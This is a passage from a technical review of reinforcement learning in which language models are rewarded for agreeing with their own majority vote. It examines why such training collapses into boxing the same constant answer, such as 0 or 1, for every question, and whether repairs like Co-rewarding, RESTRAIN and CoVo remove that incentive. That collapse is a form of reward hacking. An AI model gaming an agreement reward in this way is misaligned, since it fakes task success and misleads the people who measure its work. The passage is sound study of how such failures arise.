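where t is training time and S is the sum of the squared probabilities of the other answers. The right-hand side is positive until p reaches 1 and can't fade away before then, so p has nowhere else to settle.

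The same formula casts doubt on the geometric rate. S can't exceed (1 − p)², so the progress made at each step is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap. When the gap shrinks from 10% to 1%, progress slows by a factor of roughly 100. In this simplified model, the gap falls like 1/t, much slower than geometric decline. Real optimisers rescale their steps, so actual runs may go faster. Together, the two results are good evidence that training on a single question ends in certainty, but they don't establish how quickly.

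They also describe only the long run, and a model can improve a good deal before its policy stops exploring. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for one pass through their data, majority voting reached 67.8% on MATH-500, close to CoVo's 68.2% and slightly above the 67.4% from GRPO with true labels.

### One answer per question or one answer for everything

Neither result explains why a model would box the same number for every question. Both apply to one question at a time, and the theorem predicts that the model will keep its initial majority answer to each question.

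Suppose the first majority is right on 60% of the questions, while the average rollout is right 45% of the time. If every question settled on its first majority, accuracy would rise to 60% and would not collapse afterwards. The text would also stay coherent, because the theorem's final policy is the reference policy restricted to responses that end in the majority answer.

In the documented collapses, however, the majority answers do change. In *Co-rewarding*, their accuracy fell to near zero, which couldn't happen if they stayed the same. *Don't Peek at the Answer* tracked the number of different final answers in each batch of questions, which dropped quickly as accuracy collapsed. Eventually the model gave the same answer across different batches, so a question that started with a majority of 12 could end with a majority of 0. The theorem's main assumption therefore fails in the runs where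 a constant answer takes over.

He et al. attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the model's confidence and the correct answers. This mismatch explains why training reinforces errors, but not why correct answers to a question would lose their majority.

The missing ingredient is probably that all questions share the same weights. What follows is an interpretation, not part of the theorem. Imagine that the model's score for answer a to question x is

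z_x(a) + u(a),

where z_x belongs to that question alone and u is shared by all of them. Each update changes both. If the model sees 1,000 questions once each, each z_x gets one update and u gets 1,000.

For most answers, the changes to u roughly cancel out, because an answer such as 142 may win the vote on one question but be a mistake on others. A short, common answer such as 0 or 1 turns up on many questions, and once it wins often enough, the updates to u start pushing in the same direction. For a new question, the model has learned nothing in z_x, but u still has its full effect, so the rise in agreement on questions the model hasn't seen comes from the shared preference.

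A real model also shares its mathematical skills across questions, and improving those skills would raise agreement too. But improving them takes many coordinated changes, while boxing the same number every time takes one simple rule that ignores the prompt. *Don't Peek at the Answer* formalizes the idea in its appendix, where shared parameters make a single global answer an attracting equilibrium, one that nearby policies move towards.

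This interpretation fits He and colleagues' finding that training stayed stable on small training sets but collapsed on larger ones. Every run in that comparison had 600 steps of 32 questions. With a training set of 32, the model saw each question 600 times and could learn each answer separately. With 16,384, it saw each question about once, so most of what it learned had to apply to other questions. The run on 32 questions also stayed close to the original model, with a KL divergence of only 0.057 after 600 steps, about half the divergence with 512 questions.

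Another experiment in the paper shows how far damage can spread through shared weights. The researchers sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, took the votes once, and made 1,024 updates without recomputing anything. The training reward reached 1, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. The targets never changed, so drift in them cannot explain the drop. The settings were deliberately extreme, and the paper doesn't report that this model boxed a constant. Still, the result is hard to explain if each question is treated separately.

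Wilson and colleagues argue that the damage from wrong votes depends on whether errors on different questions push the model in a common direction, so shared weights don't make every wrong vote harmful.

### Why a small KL penalty doesn't prevent it

A KL penalty is larger for some of these policies than for others, so in principle it could favour sensible answers over a constant one. At the weight of 0.001 used in Self-Rewarded Training, it barely favours them.

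Suppose the average rollout agrees with the majority 30% of the time. Switching to a constant answer raises agreement from 0.3 to 1, a gain of 0.7. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the KL divergence would have to reach 0.7/0.001 = 700 nats per response to cancel this gain. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) This assumes the penalty sums the divergence over all tokens in a response. If it averages instead, the divergence would have to reach 700 nats per token, which is even less realistic.

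The actual KL penalty for a constant answer is far smaller, as with the boxed zeros. If the original model boxed 1 in a share q of its rollouts, a model that always boxes 1 can diverge from it by as little as −ln q nats. With q = 1%, that is 4.6 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.0046. This minimum would reach 700 nats only if the original model boxed 1 less than once in 10^304 attempts.

Settling on the question's own majority answer produces an even smaller KL divergence. If that answer had a probability of 0.3, the divergence is −ln 0.3, or 1.2 nats. The penalty therefore favours the ordinary majority answer over the constant, but only by 0.0034. In a group of 32 rollouts, a single changed vote moves the average reward by 0.031, about nine times as much.

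Even gibberish incurs only a small penalty if it is short. A token that the original model would pick once in 150,000 tries adds about 12 nats to the penalty. Ten such tokens add about 120 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.12, and it would take nearly 60 of them to cancel the gain of 0.7. This is one reason a response as odd as "espionage" followed by a boxed 1 could persist despite the penalty.

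A much larger penalty weight could make a difference. At a weight of 0.15, the penalty for always boxing 1 would be 0.69, nearly the whole gain, while the penalty for settling on the question's own majority answer would be only 0.18. But the penalty for a constant answer is smaller if the original model already wrote that answer often. At q = 10%, it would be only 0.35. A heavy penalty also holds back useful learning.

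### When people are paid to agree

Economists and computer scientists faced the same problem when they tried to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. The simplest scheme is output agreement, which pays two people if they give the same answer. The ESP Game, for example, gave points to two strangers who typed the same label for an image.

Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or poor. A good restaurant pleases 90% of its diners and a poor one pleases 50%, so 70% of all meals are pleasant. Two diners each report "good" or "bad", and each earns 1 if the reports match. The table shows the first diner's average payment for three strategies:

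| First diner | Second diner honest | Second diner always "good" | Second diner always "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always "good" | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "bad" | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

If both diners always report "good", each earns the maximum of 1 and neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Always reporting "bad" is another, and in both cases the reports give the restaurant's next customer no information.

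Honesty isn't an equilibrium here. If the second diner is honest, the first earns 0.66 by being honest and 0.70 by always reporting "good". After a bad meal, there is still a 57% chance that the other diner enjoyed theirs, so "good" is more likely to match. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) shows that output agreement draws out common knowledge, which both people know and know that they share, instead of each person's private information. In this example, the common knowledge is that most meals are pleasant, and a diner's own bad meal is private information.

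*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes a better payment method, called peer prediction. It uses each person's report to predict what another person will report, then pays the first person according to how good the prediction was. If a diner reports "bad", the method makes the prediction that fits someone who has had a bad meal, so an honest report can earn more than a dishonest one even when most people disagree with it.

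One way to score the prediction is the quadratic rule. If the prediction gave the other person's actual report a probability of q, the payment is 2q minus the sum of the squares of both predicted probabilities. For the same two diners, the average payments to the first one are:

| First diner | Second diner honest | Second diner always "good" | Second diner always "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
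| Always "good" | 0.57 | 0.88 | −0.15 |
| Always "bad" | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

A diner now does best by reporting honestly if the other diner does too. But both always reporting "good" is still an equilibrium, and it yields 0.88, compared with 0.60 when both are honest. Always reporting "bad" is also an equilibrium, though it yields less. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser acknowledge that dishonest equilibria can yield more than honesty, but suggest that people may still settle on honesty because it is a natural focal point.

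Changing the payments cannot fix this problem when diners choose between two reports and each is compared with one other diner. For honesty to be strictly best after both good and bad meals, matching a "good" report must pay more than contradicting it, and the same must hold for "bad". It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to always report "good", or for everyone to always report "bad". Honest diners sometimes match and sometimes contradict each other, so their average payment is lower than the larger of the two payments for matching. They would earn more if they all gave the report with that larger payment, whatever their meals were like.

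In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) treat coordinated false reports as a kind of collusion and look for payments that withstand it. Later scoring rules go further and penalise agreement that carries no information.

Unlike a majority vote, peer prediction can lower the reward for reports that agree but are wrong. Two diners who both swapped "good" and "bad" would earn the usual 0.66 under output agreement, but only 0.39 under the quadratic rule, because its payments reflect the fact that most meals are pleasant. That knowledge comes from outside the reports, and a majority-vote reward has nothing like it for mathematics problems.

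Rollouts can also coordinate more easily than people. Two diners who have never met would have to guess which false report the other will choose, and both may prefer to be honest anyway. All the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so a single update that favours boxing 0 affects all of them.

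## When voting rewards work although many votes are wrong

Many models trained on votes become much more accurate, even when a large share of the votes result in wrong answers. This is surprising because voting doesn't show whether the majority is right.

### Gains beyond the original vote

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on one benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after training. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

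| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Before training, the majority answer from 64 Qwen2.5-Math-7B responses was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 questions. If the model had only learned to give its original majority answer every time, it would have scored 66.4%. After training, single responses were right 83.4% of the time, and the majority answer was right 85.2% of the time. Training on one benchmark also improved the model's accuracy on the others.

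Wilson and colleagues collected results from several papers and calculated what share of the gain from true labels each method achieved. The average was 81% for Self-Rewarded Training and 110% for TTRL. The TTRL figure is too high because TTRL trained on the test questions, while its comparison model trained on different ones.

Only part of this gain comes from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions but 36.3% of the medium ones, which suggests that difficulty wasn't the only obstacle. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) likewise treats this kind of training mainly as a way to familiarise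 a model with a task. But accuracy still rose from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest questions, where responses had been shorter before training.

### Right rewards from wrong labels

Zuo and colleagues begin their explanation with what they call a "lucky hit". If the pseudo-label is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that few of them matched the pseudo-label.

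Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct, so that 92% is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that, out of 32 rollouts, five share a wrong answer and win the vote, two are right, and the other 25 give various wrong answers. Those 25 correctly get a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct. But under GRPO, the five winning rollouts each get an advantage of +2.32, while the other 27, including the two right ones, each get −0.43. On this question, training therefore reinforces only the wrong answer. If training still helps overall, the improvement has to come from other questions.

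### A question moves with its batch

Wilson and colleagues make this their starting point. Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the weights, and training adds these gradients into a single update. At 64 questions per batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other 63 questions accounted for the rest.

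The analysis covered 76 questions from the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base where the majority answer was wrong. To a first approximation, the combined update from the votes still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them.

Vote training can also correct majority answers on questions outside the training set. Of 134 hard MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of vote training on other questions, the majority answer was correct for 13 of those 66, or 20%. Wilson and colleagues would expect about 7% from sampling new responses. Only three of the 68 correct majority answers became wrong. Accounts that treat each question separately, such as the sharpening theorem, cannot explain these corrections.

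### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let T be the batch update that true labels would produce and V the update that votes produce from the same rollouts. Wilson and colleagues split V into two parts:

V = (1 − β)T + E

E is at right angles to T. The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the true-label update that the vote fails to deliver. The length of E divided by the length of T is the misdirection, m. Shrinkage acts roughly like a lower learning rate, while misdirection turns the update. The cosine of the angle between V and T, which is 1 when they point the same way, is

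(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + m²)

Now suppose a share ε of the B questions in a batch have wrong pseudo-labels. The misdirection is given by

m² = ε (s_e² / s_t²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_t]

Here s_t is the typical size of one question's true-label gradient, and s_e is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong label. The average alignment ρ_t measures how much the true-label gradients of different questions point the same way, and ρ_e measures the same for the errors.

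If the errors are uncorrelated across questions (ρ_e = 0), their total grows with the square root of the number of questions, B. The true gradients partly share a direction, so their total eventually grows in proportion to B and outgrows the errors. If the errors also share a direction, their total grows just as fast, and the misdirection levels off at ε(s_e/s_t)√(ρ_e/ρ_t).

For example, suppose 40% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, s_e equals s_t, and ρ_t is 0.02, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on questions where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was correct.

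| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Misdirection, shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

In a small batch the two kinds of error do almost the same damage, and only a large batch brings out the difference.

### Votes and true labels on five models

To find out which kind of error voting introduces, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

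Updates computed from different questions differ even when both use true labels, so comparing the vote and true-label updates directly would understate how well the two rewards agree. To correct for this, Wilson and colleagues split the questions into halves and took three cosines across the halves: vote against true labels (X), true labels against true labels (Y), and vote against vote (Z). The corrected cosine, X/√(YZ), estimates how well the two rewards would agree with unlimited questions. Because it is an estimate, it can come out slightly above 1.

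| Model before training | True labels against true labels | Vote against true labels | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On all five, the vote pointed in the same direction as the true labels, within the margin of error. The vote's errors were about as unrelated as those of a random reward.

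The table excludes questions whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, because true labels produce no update on them. The vote can still produce an update when all the rollouts are wrong. For Qwen3-4B-Base, including the excluded questions left the corrected cosine at 0.985 but raised the misdirection in a single batch from 0.43 to 0.75. The all-wrong questions are also where a stray constant would have the fewest correct answers to outvote.

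### The same number of errors, with and without a common rule

The cleanest test is to corrupt true labels on purpose. If each reward r flips at random with probability ε, its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε)T, where T is the update from the uncorrupted rewards. Flipping 30% of the rewards therefore shrinks the expected update to 40% of its original length but doesn't change its direction.

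Wilson and colleagues compared this with a rule that flipped the same share of rewards, chosen by response length, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. They used the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base each time.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
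| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the length rule turns the update slightly away from the right direction. The majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these responses, with a corrected cosine of 0.997. The number of errors a reward makes therefore matters less than whether those errors push the model the same way on every question.

### A constant answer as a shared error

Wilson and colleagues didn't test a constant boxed answer, so applying their results to the boxed zeros is an inference. A preference for 0 favours the same symbol in the same place on every question, so it should behave like the length rule rather than a random flip.

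Their closest experiment to voting picks a random response and uses its answer as the target. On average, this rewards each answer in proportion to its share of the rollouts, much as EMPO does, so it favours frequent answers on every question. Its corrected cosine was 0.961, with an interval entirely below 1, which is a small but systematic shortfall. However, the frequent answer differs between questions and may be 12 for one and 142 for another. If the same answer were frequent across all questions, the errors would probably be more strongly aligned.

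How much more aligned these errors are is unknown, but the formula shows why it could matter. Suppose the errors on questions where 0 wins have an alignment of 0.5, against 0.02 for the true gradients, and are the same size. The floor is then ε√(0.5/0.02), or 5ε. If 0 wins on 4% of the questions (ε = 0.04), the misdirection can't fall below 0.2, whatever the batch size. At 20% it can't fall below 1, so the sideways push is at least as large as the whole true-label update.

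On this reading, cancellation protects a model only until one answer starts winning on many questions at once.

### How far the match with true labels extends

Updates that match at one moment don't guarantee that two whole training runs end in the same place. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with true labels, on the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the majority vote over 64 responses was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 with vote training and 84.5% with true labels, up from 74.7% before training. The gap was much smaller for single responses. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap in a test at step 10, so having too few questions per batch probably doesn't explain it.

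Part of it may come from errors that build up over time. Across nine steps, the errors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true gradients. This weak common direction made the total error grow slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated.

The runs also lasted only 26 steps, or 6,656 questions at 256 per step. Accuracy in the DAPO run that later collapsed into boxed ones peaked at about that point (6,400 to 9,600 questions), though that run had made many more updates by then. Entropy rose sharply after step 15 in Wilson and colleagues' vote run, a phase they didn't analyse. Entropy also rose during the DAPO collapse, but a rise alone doesn't show that the vote run was starting to collapse.

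### Small question sets

Training repeatedly on a few questions often avoids collapse, even though errors should accumulate. Shafayat and colleagues think their run on the 30 AIME 2024 questions stayed accurate because the model soon settled on a stable answer to each question, which stalled training before accuracy could collapse.

The drawback is that the model also stops learning from training. The gains were fairly small when measured by majority votes before and after training, and they were larger on larger test sets.

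He and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Training on 40 AMC questions improved accuracy on those questions and on AIME 2024, then levelled off. With the same batch size, training on all of DAPO made accuracy rise and then fall, as usual. When they repeated their comparison of set sizes with three random seeds, every run on 512 DAPO questions collapsed and none of the runs on 32 did.

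They then tried to build a small training set on which voting rewards would fail. They sampled 64 responses per question and selected 32 DAPO questions on which the most common answer was wrong and held more than 40% of the votes. Training used votes among only eight rollouts, so in a few early steps the vote gave the correct answer on one or two questions. After 100 steps, it gave the correct answer on none. The model became more certain of wrong answers to its training questions, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved.

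Unrelated errors could partly explain this, since 32 wrong answers to 32 different questions may not push the model in any consistent direction. The model may also have learned something unrelated to the answers, such as finishing its responses and boxing a result. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, so the experiment needs to be repeated on another model family before we can conclude much about voting from it.

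### Questions that went from right to wrong

Average accuracy can rise even as a model gets worse at some questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked each question through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, they classed 21.6% of questions as degraded and 0.7% as learned. They conclude that most of the apparent gain comes from sharpening on questions the model could already solve.

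Lin and colleagues also describe how the damage happens. On questions that ended up wrong, the correct answer often won votes early in training. Then the majority answer stopped changing, and the correct answer almost disappeared from the rollouts. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the share of votes it won on such questions fell from about 58% to near zero. Some decline was inevitable because they chose questions that ended up wrong, but a fall this steep suggests that training removes correct answers that once had a real chance of winning.

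The ratio of 31 degraded questions to each learned one is much weaker evidence. The two categories have very different entry requirements:

| Accuracy on a question, early → late | Category |
|---|---|
| 0.65 → 0.40 | Degraded |
| 0.10 → 0.55 | Learned |
| 0.30 → 0.90 | Marginal stable |
| 0.10 → 0.45 | Always wrong |

A question can count as degraded if accuracy on it falls by 25 points, but may not count as learned even if accuracy rises by 60. The early accuracy is also measured over the first three checkpoints, when the model may already have improved. Lin and colleagues class 74.4% of Qwen3-4B's questions as reliably solved from the start, which requires an early accuracy of at least 70% on each. But before training, the model's accuracy was 52.9% on MATH-500 and below 20% on the other three benchmarks. They therefore probably counted much of the model's improvement as existing ability.

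Most of the total also comes from one model. On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama figures are hard to reconcile. Accuracy on degraded questions fell by 63 points on average, so it can't have ended above 37%. Even with the most favourable values for the other categories, overall accuracy at the end of training would be about 31%. But Lin and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The 52.1% figure might come from an earlier checkpoint.

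### Why the findings differ

Despite these problems, Lin and colleagues' results show the opposite trend from those of Wilson and colleagues, who saw 13 wrong majorities become right and three right ones become wrong. The two groups trained their models very differently.

| Study | Questions per step | Passes through the questions | Questions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 256 | Less than one | Held out |
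| He and colleagues, 32 questions | 32 | 600 | Trained on and held out |
| Lin and colleagues | 8 | 30 or 60 | Trained on |

Batch size is the most obvious possible explanation. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a batch needs more than about 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model, before the part of the true gradients that questions share outweighs the part specific to each question. With only eight questions, there are few other gradients to offset an error. At that batch size, a question's own gradient caused 30% of the change in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's output on that question, compared with 3% for Qwen3-4B-Base, so a wrong vote affected the output on its own question far more in the Llama model. Lin and colleagues also found that the Llama model was damaged most.

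Repeated training on the same questions probably matters too. Zuo and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 for ten passes and raised its score from 43.9% to 61.6%. Lin and colleagues made 30 passes with the same method and got 52.1%. Wilson and colleagues' account predicts trouble when errors on the same questions keep accumulating, although they didn't test this.

He and colleagues trained for 600 passes without a collapse, which contradicts this less than it seems to. The wrong answers to their 32 selected training questions did become permanent, and the model showed no learning on those questions. It improved on held-out questions, so a study has to test both sets to detect both the entrenched errors and the improvement.

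The size of the question set may explain some of the rest. MATH-500, where Lin and colleagues saw the most damage, has 500 questions, close to the 512 at which He and colleagues' runs always collapsed. On the smaller AMC set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct degraded on only 1.2% of the questions, although it could have degraded on many more, since it kept 48.2% reliably solved. But for the same number of passes, a larger set also means more updates, about 1,900 for MATH-500, and the extra updates alone could have caused the damage.

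The length of the runs may also explain why results on stored labels differ. Shafayat and colleagues found that stored labels worked about as well as fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model were almost as accurate as fresh votes, but by step 20 they delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. That is a disadvantage in a run of 26 steps, but the added stability of stored labels may outweigh it in a longer run.

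## What the proposed repairs do to the constant answer

Stopping early, storing the votes and keeping to easy questions all limit what a model can learn from voting. Other repairs change how the training program calculates the reward, and most reportedly make training steadier and raise accuracy. To test whether these repairs remove the incentive behind the collapse, we can check whether a model that already boxes 0 for every prompt would still earn the highest reward.

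### Votes from a reworded question

*Co-rewarding* proposes three versions of a repair of the same name. In the first, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every training question with new wording and a new real-world setting but the same mathematics and answer. The policy then writes eight rollouts for each form of the question, and the majority answer to one form becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

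Taking the label from a reworded question helps when an error depends on the wording. Suppose the original question is how many edges a cube has, and five of eight rollouts misread "edges" as "faces" and answer 6, while three answer 12. The reworded question is how many rods it takes to build a wire cube, and most rollouts answer 12. An ordinary vote on the original question would reinforce 6, but the label comes from the reworded question, so the three rollouts that answered 12 earn the reward.

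A constant answer doesn't depend on the wording. If every box holds 0, then 0 wins the vote on each form of the question, every rollout matches its label, and the average reward is 1. Rewording therefore doesn't penalize the constant answer, and the paper claims only that it makes such trivial solutions harder to reach.

Rewording the question probably does not make it harder for the constant answer to win the vote. A model that habitually boxes 1 does so equally often in both forms of the question, so 1 needs about the same share of rollouts to win either vote. Rewording removes the reward for mistakes that appear in only one form, so the answers that still earn it are mostly the correct ones and the constant.

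The results fit this reasoning. Training stayed stable on MATH but still collapsed on the harder DAPO questions. The paper suggests this is because the MATH rewordings were more varied, since they raised sentence complexity by about 9%, compared with 4% for DAPO. The difficulty of the DAPO questions is at least as good an explanation, because a constant answer needs fewer votes to win on hard questions.

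Some of the reported gain also comes from training on more questions. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH with ordinary voting, it scored 89.8% on GSM8K. Ordinary voting on the original and reworded questions together gave 93.5%, and using the answers to each version as labels for the other gave 93.7%. On MATH500, the three scores were 79.8%, 80.2% and 81.2%, so exchanging labels accounted for most of the improvement there.

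Changing the answer format might do more than changing the question. The paper tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after ordinary voting on DAPO made it collapse:

| Test | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.4% | 2.8% |
| GSM8K | 64.1% | 4.9% |
| CRUX (predicting program output) | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 51.1% | 50.2% |

The model lost nearly all of its accuracy on the mathematics tests but almost none on the two tests that are scored without a boxed answer. This supports the idea that the habit is tied to the answer box much more strongly than a single sound response to a CRUX question does. It also suggests a variant in which the labels for boxed answers come from rollouts that report their answers in another format. That would probably work at first, but a model that learned to put 0 in both places would again get an average reward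 of 1.

### A teacher that follows the student

The second version of Co-rewarding takes its votes from a teacher, a copy of the policy whose weights change more slowly. After each step, the program updates the teacher by

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × policy,

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the run. The teacher writes eight rollouts of its own for each question, and its majority answer is the pseudo-label for the policy's eight.

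If the policy suddenly started boxing 0 for every prompt, the teacher would keep answering normally for a while, so the zeros would earn very little, as they do with stored labels. But once the teacher catches up and also boxes 0 for every prompt, the average reward is 1.

The teacher follows the policy very slowly in the reported runs. After 300 steps, roughly the length of the DAPO runs, the original model would still make up about 22% of the teacher's weights. If the policy had switched to answering with zeros halfway through, its weights from after the switch would make up only about 25% of the teacher's. (These figures are a rough guide, because a mixture of weights doesn't produce the same mixture of answers.) Over 3,000 steps on the same schedule, almost nothing of the original would remain. The experiments therefore show that a slow teacher delays the collapse, but they were too short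 to show that it prevents one.

Within that length, training stayed stable on every model and dataset in the paper. With DAPO questions, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 73.4% for ordinary voting and 83.6% for training with an answer key. The advantage over ordinary voting is larger than 4.4 points, because the 73.4% was measured before the ordinary-voting model collapsed.

Freezing the teacher would remove the constant answer as an optimum, but it also lowers accuracy. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO, a frozen teacher lowered the GSM8K score from 94.0% to 88.4% and the MATH500 score from 80.6% to 78.0%. With the 4B model, a frozen teacher's labels stayed at about 25% correct, while the moving teacher's labels improved. However, the updates that improve the labels can also lead the teacher to use a constant answer as the label.

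The third version combines the other two by having the teacher vote on the reworded question. With the 4B model, it scored 79.2% on MATH500, slightly better than either of the others. But if the policy and teacher both always box 0, the policy still receives full reward.

### Softer votes and a penalty for scattered answers

Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, keep the votes from the current policy but change how much each vote counts. Their method has three parts:

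- Every distinct answer serves as a target in turn, and the program adds up the resulting losses. An answer with vote share f_j gets the weight w_j = g(f_j) / Σ g(f_l), where g is a bell-shaped curve that favours common answers.
- If no answer gets at least three of 16 votes, every reward becomes 0 and the program subtracts 1 from every advantage, which makes all 16 rollouts less likely.
- Each question has a fixed weight that depends on how often the untrained model agreed with itself, so questions that left it uncertain count for less.

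The table applies the first part to the earlier cube question, with eight rollouts. It assumes the curve peaks at a share of 1 and has a width of 0.5, the width that worked best in the paper. It leaves out clipping and the question's weight.

| Answers in the boxes | Most common answer, ordinary vote | Most common answer, RESTRAIN | Each other answer, ordinary vote | Each other answer, RESTRAIN |
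|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 12s, then 6, 8 and 24 | +0.77 | +0.24 | −1.29 | −0.40 |
| Seven 0s and one 12 | +0.38 | +0.24 | −2.65 | −1.68 |
| Eight 0s | 0 | 0 | (none) | (none) |

The softer vote slows training most when the answers are scattered, which is when the majority is least reliable. It still discourages the last correct rollout in the middle row. In the bottom row, every rollout matches the only target, 0, so the constant answer earns full reward.

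The penalty doesn't affect the constant answer either. The paper's abstract mentions penalising overconfident rollouts, but the published algorithm applies the penalty only when too few rollouts agree, and a constant answer gets all 16 votes.

The penalty makes the constant answer harder to establish. On a hard question whose leading answer has two of 16 votes, the constant answer wins an ordinary vote once it fills about 11% of the boxes. RESTRAIN does not reinforce any answer with fewer than three votes, which raises the threshold to about 19%.

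RESTRAIN seems to make a large practical difference. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on DAPO questions, TTRL began to collapse after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN remained stable. RESTRAIN averaged 51.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for training with an answer key. Without RESTRAIN's softer vote, training collapsed and the model averaged 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 38.0%. Without the penalty, it averaged 42.1%.

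RESTRAIN nearly ties with training on the answer key only because of one benchmark, the science and technology part of MMLU, where it scored 80.9% and training on the answer key scored 73.7%. On the four mathematics benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1% and training on the answer key averaged 49.0%. The mathematics results are a safer guide because MMLU is multiple choice, and Lyu found that a change of answer format on multiple-choice questions can look like a large gain in ability. RESTRAIN's mathematics average is still about six points higher than TTRL's.

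### Rewarding the path to the answer

CoVo, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed after noting that a model could answer 0 to everything, looks at the working as well as the answer. It splits each rollout into steps. At each one, it calculates how likely the policy would be to give each of the final answers found in the group if it had to answer immediately. The distance from a partial solution s to an answer y is

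d(s, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ_j ln π(y_j | s, y_<j),

the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. Two measures follow from it:

- Consistency is the share of steps at which the rollout's own final answer is the closest one.
- Volatility is how far through the working a different answer was last the closest.

Consistency and volatility separate right from wrong answers well in an ordinary model. On MMLU, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones, while volatility averaged 0.31 and 0.82, respectively.

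CoVo represents each rollout as a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. Rollouts with the same answer share one reward, the length of their average vector, so volatility lowers the reward only when it differs among those rollouts. At the same consistency, rollouts that all have a volatility of 0.9 earn as much as rollouts that all have a volatility of 0.1. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that higher volatility always lowers the reward.

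If all the rollouts box 0, 0 is the only candidate, so it is automatically the closest at every step. Consistency is 1, volatility is 0, and this part of the reward is at its maximum. Zhang and colleagues set aside questions on which all rollouts agree because they usually offer nothing to learn from, so the constant answer goes uncorrected.

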